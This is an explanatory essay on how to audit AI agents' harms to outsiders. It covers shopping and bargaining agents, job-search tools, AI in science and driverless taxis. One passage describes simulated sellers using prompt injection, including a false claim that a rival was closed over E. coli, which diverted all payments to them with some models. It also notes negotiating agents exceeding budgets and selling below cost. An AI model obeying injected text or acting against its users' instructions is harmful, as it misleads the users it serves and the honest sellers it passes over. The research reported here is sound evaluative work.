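
Response speed mattered more than anything else Bansal and colleagues measured. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely took the third. If the offers are equally good, taking the first does the customer no harm, but the slower restaurants lose the sale. Every restaurant would then have reason to invest in faster replies before better food, which would hurt customers too.

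Some of the simulated businesses also cheated. Some put invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. One such message falsely claimed that the health department had closed a named rival after an E. coli outbreak. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of the tactics, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time, which an audit that tested only for manipulation would have missed.

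A seller can take business from others without lying. Besbes and colleagues gave one seller in the mock shop an AI helper that could see the page and every product's market share. The helper rewrote the seller's product description to appeal to the buying agent, under instructions not to invent features. The researchers ran 200 purchases before the change and 200 after, with the same shuffles. The seller's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

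The effects were uneven, which the averages don't show. In three quarters of the cases the rewrite made no statistically significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Its competitors lost those sales even though their products, prices and descriptions hadn't changed. If the competitors all hired helpers too, the gains might cancel out and leave everybody paying for rewrites. The experiment didn't test this, because it changed only one listing at a time.

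### Bargaining with a weaker agent

When agents haggle, an audit must separate the value an agent creates from the value it takes from someone else. Suppose a chair is worth $10 to its owner and $30 to a buyer. A sale at any price in between creates $20 of value. If the owner gets a better agent and the price rises from $18 to $23, the owner gains $5 at the buyer's expense and the total stays the same. If the two agents fail to agree, the $20 is lost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) draws this distinction for firms and their suppliers by comparing agents' bargains with those that game theory predicts for ideal negotiators.

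In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Average discounts differed by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Some agents failed their users more plainly by exceeding the budget, selling below cost or paying more than the retail price. Buyers' agents with generous budgets also settled too readily, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price.

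Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested similar agents with real people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged goods in only one of the four, an all-Opus version in which agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

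In the mixed markets, people did better with Opus than with Haiku, completing about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so these figures may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding opportunities.

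The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

That split is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. It is consistent with chance, but also with a real preference for Opus, and the same proportions would have been statistically significant with about 90 people. The participants were also judging mixed-market deals that never went ahead. Someone who had handed over a bike for $38 and then heard about the $65 might have minded more. Still, the two agents would have scored almost the same on a satisfaction survey. To detect the disadvantage, an auditor has to find out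 what another agent would have got for the same item.

The user's skill may matter as well. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and found that these people varied widely in how well they got an agent to pursue their goals. The participants' gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. According to Imas, outcomes were, if anything, more unequal than when people negotiated directly.

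Project Deal, by contrast, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Both results could be right, since aggressive bargaining is only one of many things people might ask for. But an auditor who tests an agent only with an expert's instructions could miss the losses of users who write worse ones.

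### More trade, fewer sellers

Agents could also concentrate sales among fewer sellers. Besbes and colleagues found that agents often sent most of the demand to a few products and ignored others completely. A model update could then change market shares. A toothpaste maker might lose half its sales overnight because an AI company it had never dealt with updated its model.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares agents with people who had played the same market game in an earlier experiment. About 50–60% of the human sellers took part. Agent participation was generally higher, often close to 100%, but trade among the agents was much more concentrated. An auditor who counted only participants would have judged the agents' market healthier.

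The pattern may persist in newer models. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories. In 28 of them, all the models chose the same product first, perhaps because it was good. Quality alone is less likely to explain why Claude models tend to recommend Claude Code as a coding agent and OpenAI's models tend to recommend OpenAI's Codex, although some GPT models did recommend Claude.

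Agents can also increase the total gains people share. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with help from an AI advisor that suggested moves, a coach that gave feedback, or a delegate that bargained for them. All three used the same model, but the group's combined gains rose significantly only with delegates. With the other two, people filtered the AI's advice and lost some of the benefit. Yet 44% of participants preferred the advisor, and only 19% preferred the delegate. This complicates a suggestion by Bansal and colleagues that agents should assist people rather than replace them in high-stakes purchases, because keeping control may be worthwhile to each person but reduce the group's gains.

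### What a simulated market cannot show

The design of a test can change its result even when the model stays the same. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured certain positions in the mock shop, but chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in Microsoft's market. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low ranking hurt a listing less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, but more reasoning effort reduced this bias in every model that showed it. A deployer that cut reasoning effort to save money could therefore increase the bias without changing the model.

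This is a problem for simulations that assume a bias instead of measuring it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform and sellers that exploit agents' weaknesses, and it assumes that a product's position influences agents' choices about eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. That assumption may be accurate for some agents from 2025, but it would badly misrepresent an agent that reads the whole page carefully.

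Newer, better models show the same broad pattern as earlier ones. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large reward for the platform's endorsement.

Other limits have little to do with the model. Nobody in Microsoft's market learned from experience, so a restaurant that lost every sale by replying late kept replying late. The simulated customers wanted exactly what their files listed and could not regret a purchase. Nobody paid the shopping agents to favour a restaurant, so they had no reason to be disloyal, and any harm they did to customers came from mistakes.

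Every shopper in that market had an agent, as did everyone in Project Deal, so neither experiment could show what happens to people who shop without one. They might pay more or find that the good bikes are already gone. To measure this, researchers would have to give agents to some people in a real market and track the others.

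## Job applications: when one person's gain is another's loss

Economists have run experiments of this kind in real job markets, although they provided counselling or computerised advice rather than AI agents. Employment is a good place to look for harm to outsiders because a vacancy usually goes to one person, so helping one applicant can keep another from getting the job.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

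Suppose that 100 equally qualified people apply for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Then 50 of them get an agent that spots vacancies early and tailors every application. Seven users (14%) and three non-users (6%) get jobs. The agent's maker could truthfully advertise that its users are more than twice as likely as non-users to get a job. But there are still only 10 jobs, and the agent has just moved two of them from non-users to users.

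The advertisement is misleading because it compares users with people the agent has made worse off. Technology companies can easily make this mistake because they often use A/B tests, which give a new feature to a random selection of people and compare them with everyone else. Random selection makes the two groups alike at the start. But *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* warns that when people interact, the feature can also affect the comparison group. Here an A/B test would show a gain of eight percentage points, although the agent has raised a user's chance by only four.

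Vaccine researchers face a similar problem, because vaccinating one person can also protect their neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how statisticians separate the effects. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) credits the usual definitions to a 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran. For the job agent, let s be the share of applicants who use it, U(s) the percentage of users who get a job at that share, and N(s) the percentage of non-users who do. N(0) is the percentage who get a job when nobody has an agent.

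direct effect = U(s) − N(s)

spillover = N(s) − N(0)

overall effect = s × U(s) + (1 − s) × N(s) − N(0)

In the example, the direct effect is 14 − 6 = 8 points and the spillover is 6 − 10 = −4 points. The overall effect also equals the spillover plus s times the direct effect, which gives −4 + 0.5 × 8 = 0.

All three depend on the share of people with agents. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) notes that decision makers obviously want to know the overall effect, but that it is meaningful only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. The next table extends the example by assuming that a user is always 14/6 times as likely to get a job as a non-user.

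| Share with an agent | Users who get a job | Non-users who get a job | Direct effect | Spillover | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 11.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 6.1 | −5.5 | 0 |

Early users do very well and reduce each non-user's chance of success only slightly. By the time 90% of applicants have agents, a user's chance is barely better than before the agent existed, but giving up the agent would cut it by more than half, so users keep paying for it.

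An agent could raise or lower overall hiring. It might find people for jobs that would otherwise stay empty, or it might send employers so many applications that some give up. To measure the effect, an auditor needs to know N(0), the level of hiring without the agent, which nobody can observe once the agent is in use everywhere.

### The French experiment

Researchers can preserve N(0) by keeping the treatment out of some places. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) describes a two-level method. Researchers randomly choose what share of people in each area will get the treatment, then randomly choose which people get it. Comparing treated and untreated people within an area gives the direct effect, and comparing untreated people across areas with different treated shares gives the spillover.

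Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this method to test a French programme for graduates under 30 who had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable openings. The agencies earned most of their fee only if the participant found a job lasting more than six months and was still employed six months later.

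The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who got the offers. The main results, from a survey eight months later, cover 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start. The figures below are differences in percentage points.

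| Comparison | Fixed-term job of six months or more | Any lasting job, including permanent ones |
|---|---|---|
| People with an offer and people without one, in programme areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People without an offer in programme areas and people in 0% areas | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People with an offer and people in 0% areas | +1.0 | +0.3 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the top row, which is statistically significant for both kinds of job. The bottom row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent benefit in lasting jobs came from the poor results of people without an offer.

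Only 43% of the unemployed people offered the programme took part, so the effects per participant are larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found lasting jobs because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 untreated people in the same areas lost out on one. They warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, because the margin of error includes zero, but they couldn't rule out that the programme had created no jobs overall.

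Displacement makes the programme much worse value for money. It cost €585 more per person than the usual service. Without the 0% areas, the researchers would have concluded that €100,000 put 9.7 more people into lasting jobs within eight months. With displacement included, the same spending put no more people into lasting jobs overall. Even the participants' advantage over other job seekers had disappeared by 12 months.

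The evidence for displacement is weaker than it may seem from these figures. The spillover on fixed-term jobs could be due to chance, and the spillover on all lasting jobs is significant only at the 10% level. Displacement is clear among men but not among women, and the researchers have no solid explanation for this. The harm also did not clearly increase with the share of people who got offers. That may be because eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of young job seekers, so even moving from a 25% area to a 75% area added less than 10 percentage points to the share of all young job seekers with an offer.

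Some of the people who lost jobs to participants may not have been in the study. In *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), a set of slides on the experiment, the team asks whether it had the right labour market. An audit of a job agent could miss such people too if it tracked only potential users, because a school leaver who has never heard of the agent could still lose a job to someone who uses it.

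Displacement was worst when jobs were scarce. In areas of high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, participants were 14.5 percentage points more likely to find lasting work than other eligible people nearby, whose own chances fell by 7.7 points. Elsewhere, the researchers detected no significant displacement. An agent that passes an audit when jobs are plentiful could therefore harm other applicants in a downturn, even if its software hasn't changed.

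### When users crowd one another out

The spillover formula above covers only effects on non-users, but users can also hinder each other. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, an experiment with all of the roughly 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark. The treatment was closer to an AI agent than the French caseworkers were. On the public employment website, which claimants had to visit at least once a week, some people saw how many vacancies there were in their chosen occupations. Others saw alternative occupations that an algorithm picked based on the successful moves of similar workers, and a third group saw both.

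The researchers varied the share of people who received advice from region to region. Where fewer than half received it, either kind of advice alone raised users' earnings and working hours by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. The team's own short summary in IZA World of Labor gives the gain as "more than 5%". Where more than three quarters received advice, users did no better than the control group. People without advice did no worse, and if anything slightly better, when more of the others had it.

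Job application records suggest why. The tool gave similar people similar advice, so in regions where most people had it, they applied for the same kinds of jobs and competed with one another. People who never saw the advice faced less competition. An audit that looked only for harm to non-users would have passed the tool and missed that its benefit vanished as more people got it. The auditor also has to compare U(s) at low and high shares. Early results from a town where few people have a job agent are a poor guide to what later customers will get, especially if every copy recommends the same vacancies.

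### When a good letter stops meaning anything

An AI tool can also hurt applicants by making it harder for employers to tell who is good. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023, the site gave freelancers with certain paid memberships a button that wrote the proposal for them. The tool automated the part of applying that took the most effort, but it was not an agent, since the freelancer still had to choose the job and send the application.

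The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the task. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18, counting the questions about tailoring double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and the application.

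Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers who put more effort into their proposals tended to write higher-scoring ones, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the proposal but not the effort behind it. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149.

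The button broke that connection. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. From late March 2024, a better letter was worth only about $15 to employers and no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well. Employers seem to have relied more on reputation instead. The value they placed on a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from about $28 to $46, which would tend to favour established freelancers over newcomers.

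None of this shows whether employers began to hire worse freelancers. The data don't measure ability directly, and AI may also have changed how productive freelancers were and which jobs employers posted. So Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Able freelancers find it easier to write a good letter, so their letters are better on average. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signalling in 1973. Employers use the letter, the price and the freelancer's profile to guess ability, and hire whoever looks like the best value.

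The researchers fitted the model to the earlier data, then simulated the same market as if writing a letter took no effort, so that employers could learn nothing from the letters. The table separates what happened on the site from the simulated results.

| Measure | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 to 63 | Observed |
| Chance that an application wins the job | Down 55% | Observed |
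| Share of jobs for which someone was hired | Down 3% | Observed |
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | Down 19% | Simulated |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% | Simulated |
| Average wage | Down 5% | Simulated |
| Freelancers' total gains | Down 4% | Simulated |
| Employers' total gains | Up by less than 1% | Simulated |

The observed figures look a lot like the example with 10 jobs. Applications per job more than doubled while the share of jobs filled hardly changed, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed. The comparison is only between two periods, so it doesn't show that AI caused the whole rise in applications.

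In the model, able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily compete on price once their letters no longer show their ability. Their profiles don't help much, because differences between profiles account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most in the simulation, with their chance of getting hired falling by 24%. Employers get less able freelancers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before.

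The 19% fall is for a simulated extreme case in which letters carry no information, whereas employers on the real site still gave them some weight in 2024. The average winning bid there did fall by just under 5%, from $113 to $108, which fits the simulation but may have other causes. The evidence seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The tool's harm is awkward to audit because the tool looks good to its users, for whom it wrote well-tailored letters in seconds. The people it hurt included skilled freelancers who still wrote their own letters. A bias test of an employer's hiring software would be unlikely to detect this harm, because the software could treat every group alike and still be unable to recognise these freelancers' skill. Measuring the combined gains of freelancers and employers wouldn't reveal it either, since they fell by only 1% in the simulation.

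### More papers on fewer topics

A gain to individuals can also come with a loss that no particular person bears. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots or agents. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.37 years earlier.

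To measure breadth, the researchers used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. They took samples of papers, found the centre of each sample, and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

breadth = the largest value of ‖p − c‖

Here p is the position of a paper and c is the centre. The median breadth was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. One outlying paper can change this measure a lot, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, how evenly papers were spread over topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that crowds of scientists were working on popular problems without building on each other's work.

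The study's abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but comparing AI papers with other papers can't establish that. Suppose a hundred laboratories use AI to study genomes, where data are plentiful, and their papers cluster together. Science has become narrower if half of those laboratories gave up work on fossils to do this, but not if they would all have studied genomes anyway. The comparison could give the same result in both cases. In the terms of the hiring example, it gives U(s) and N(s) but not N(0).

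The evidence for individual gains has a similar weakness, because productive scientists with good data may be more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were alike and still found an advantage, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out differences in money, ambition or topic. They acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI and scientific impact. The results are good evidence that AI use and scientific impact are correlated, and a reason to test whether one causes the other.

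In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction after the release of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development has not shown a similar shift so far. The two studies may be compatible, because Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most where data were already abundant, whereas AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. If so, an auditor would have to check how a particular tool affects the supply of data, rather than assume that AI in general narrows or broadens science.

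### Rolling out an agent so that someone can audit it

Companies often release products in stages anyway. If an auditor chose the stages at random, the release itself could provide the missing comparison. For a job agent, the audit might go like this:

1. Choose towns whose residents mostly compete for jobs with one another, and record hiring and pay in each for several months.
2. Draw lots to decide whether 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of job seekers in each town will get an offer of the agent.
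3. Draw lots within each town to decide who gets the offers.
4. Follow everybody who is looking for work, including people who turned the agent down or could never have had it.
5. Calculate the direct effect, the spillover and the overall effect at each share.

The auditor should compare people by whether they were offered the agent, not by whether they used it, because those who choose to use it may be keener to find work. The auditor also needs the 0% towns to learn what happens when nobody is offered the agent. Jiang and colleagues describe an Indian experiment that offered health insurance to 50%, 70% or 90% of households in a village. Comparing those villages can show whether a wider offer crowds the local hospitals, but not what would have happened in a village with no offers.

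If every town must get the agent eventually, the auditor can randomize the order and compare the towns that have it with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last town gets the agent, so the stages need to be long enough for effects to appear. In France, eight months was long enough to see a benefit but too short to see it disappear. But over a year or more, the developer may well replace the model, and the last towns would be testing a different agent.

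*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that simple randomisation, without a separate lottery among areas, is enough to identify spillovers as long as every possible allocation has some chance of occurring. With groups of four or five people, chance will produce some groups in which nobody has an agent and others in which everyone does. Simple randomisation works much less well for towns. If 1,000 job seekers in each town toss a coin to decide whether they use the agent, nearly every town will end up with between 47% and 53% using it, and an auditor would learn almost nothing about what happens at 10% or 90%.

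The main difficulty is the number of towns needed. Suppose that hiring rates among non-users typically differ by about three percentage points from town to town for unrelated reasons. Comparing 20 towns that have the agent with 20 that don't would then give a margin of error of nearly two points. That is precise enough to detect a spillover of −4 points, but getting the margin down to one point would take about 70 towns in each group. Surveying more people in each town would hardly help. The French team had 235 areas and selected nearly 30,000 people to survey, and its estimates were still imprecise. Even for vaccines, *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes two-stage trials as "rarely conducted or justified".

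The auditor would also need records on non-users, which the AI company doesn't have. The Danish team got them by working with the public employment agency and using national records of jobs and earnings.

The ethics are harder than in most drug trials, where the people at risk have usually agreed to take part. Someone without an agent in a 75% town may miss out on a job because of the experiment without ever knowing about it. The best defence is that the company would otherwise release the agent everywhere, exposing the same people to the same competition without anyone measuring the harm. That justifies randomising a release that is already going to happen, but not creating one for research. The auditor could announce the trial publicly and agree in advance to stop it if hiring among non-users falls beyond a set limit. Promising everyone the agent afterwards is weak compensation because,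 as at the clinic, nobody has an advantage once everybody has an agent.

Contamination is probably the biggest practical problem. The method assumes that what happens in one town doesn't affect another, but people commute, and anyone can download a rival agent. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, and the results held when the researchers left out the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme bordered each other. Even so, the team dropped its last three monthly intakes because the government had started a second, better-paid programme and the private agencies had begun enrolling people from the control group in it.

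This leakage usually makes an agent look less harmful than it is, because people in the comparison towns face some of the same competition. Remote work increases the leakage, since applicants can compete for jobs in other towns. On a global site such as Freelancer.com, randomizing by town would be pointless. An auditor could instead randomize by type of work, giving agents to people who apply for logo design but not to those who apply for data entry, although freelancers who do both would still spread some of the effect between the groups.

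## Driverless cars: counting harm to other road users

Driverless taxis are easier to study than job agents, because human drivers still use the same streets and the police already record their crashes. A driverless taxi is an agent that takes a destination from its passenger and makes the driving decisions on the way. Those decisions also affect people who didn't choose to use the taxi, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

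The best-documented operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. A week before the article appeared, California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". The two facts are compatible because they concern different roads and different kinds of evidence.

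### How the comparison works

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a level of severity and count the crashes that reach it. The 82% figure is for crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the car, was reportedly hurt, whoever was at fault.
2. Divide that count by the miles the cars drove without a human driver.
3. Estimate how often human drivers have such crashes on similar roads.
4. Divide the driverless rate by the human rate and subtract the result from one.

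reduction = 1 − (driverless rate ÷ human rate)

Waymo's safety page gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its driverless cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that means about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%.

The human rate takes the most work to estimate. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are generally more common in dense parts of a city. Finally, it adjusts for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the federal government estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, but the comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report every crash with an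 alleged injury.

Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers.

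### Who has checked it

Waymo did the analysis itself, but journal reviewers examined the method in earlier papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that driverless car companies had reported to the government between July 2021 and December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes or possibly for only 22%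 of the 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The 81% and 82% reductions are similar, but the crash rates behind them differ widely. IIHS put the human rate for injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate. In San Francisco, IIHS's estimate was 1.27 and Waymo's was 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes and the extra weight it gives to the areas where it drives most. IIHS also counted fewer Waymo crashes, 0.28 per million miles instead of 0.67, because it dropped those that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Each team treated Waymo's cars and human drivers consistently, so the ratios came out about the same. An auditor who compared Waymo's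 0.67 with IIHS's 1.49 would have mixed the two methods and reported a reduction of only 55%.

Comparisons with other human benchmarks gave similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the claims study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

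Waymo's good results don't necessarily extend to other driverless cars, though. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars' crash rates in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers. Waymo did better than the humans, but Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, did much worse.

Even IIHS had to take its mileage figures from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and companies other than Waymo release little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. If rear-end collisions make up a growing share of a company's crashes, its cars may be getting hit from behind more often or having fewer crashes of other kinds.

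Raw crash counts are an even worse measure, because they partly reflect how many cars a company has on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in the year to 19 November, but few driverless cars belong to anyone else. In Los Angeles County, Waymo's reported crashes rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

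### Outsiders and rare events

An overall injury rate mixes passengers with everyone else. Waymo's figures by type of crash come closer to showing what happens to outsiders.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
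| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The last row shows the smallest improvement because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. IIHS found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the 40% reduction could just about be due to chance.

Empty taxis lower the overall injury rate because they have nobody inside to hurt, and nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. The pedestrian and cyclist rows also help address this problem, because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian.

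Chance affects the estimates more when crashes are rarer. With 182 crashes, the usual margin of error is about twice the square root of the count, or 27 either way, which puts the reduction between roughly 80% and 85%. This ignores error in the human rate, which could be larger than that margin. The IIHS sample contained only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. The estimated rate was 1.19 times the human one, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures are far more informative because they cover over five times as many miles.

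Deaths are rarer still. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Driving 50 million miles without one is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safer, since a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of doing the same. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, but an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 15% chance of three or fewer. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a separate finding on deaths.

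### Conduct that a crash rate misses

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into places where people were working, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

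Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other follows a collision and concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November.

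None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. But freeway data wouldn't have helped much either, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. If one incursion in 200 hurts a worker, the cars could enter a hundred construction sites and, more likely than not, add nothing to the injury count, even though the workers would have good reason to object.

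Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into crime scenes. Waymo answered that the problems were largely isolated. Human drivers do these things too, but without knowing how often, nobody can tell whether Waymos are worse. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on whether they drive better than humans.

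A Waymo may sometimes contribute to a crash without being in it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that an SUV steered round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so under the company's rules the crash doesn't count. The rule is fair as a comparison, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, but it excludes the kind of harm that an overcautious car is likely to cause. The same article reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, and found that most were caused by other drivers' mistakes and that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive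 caution.

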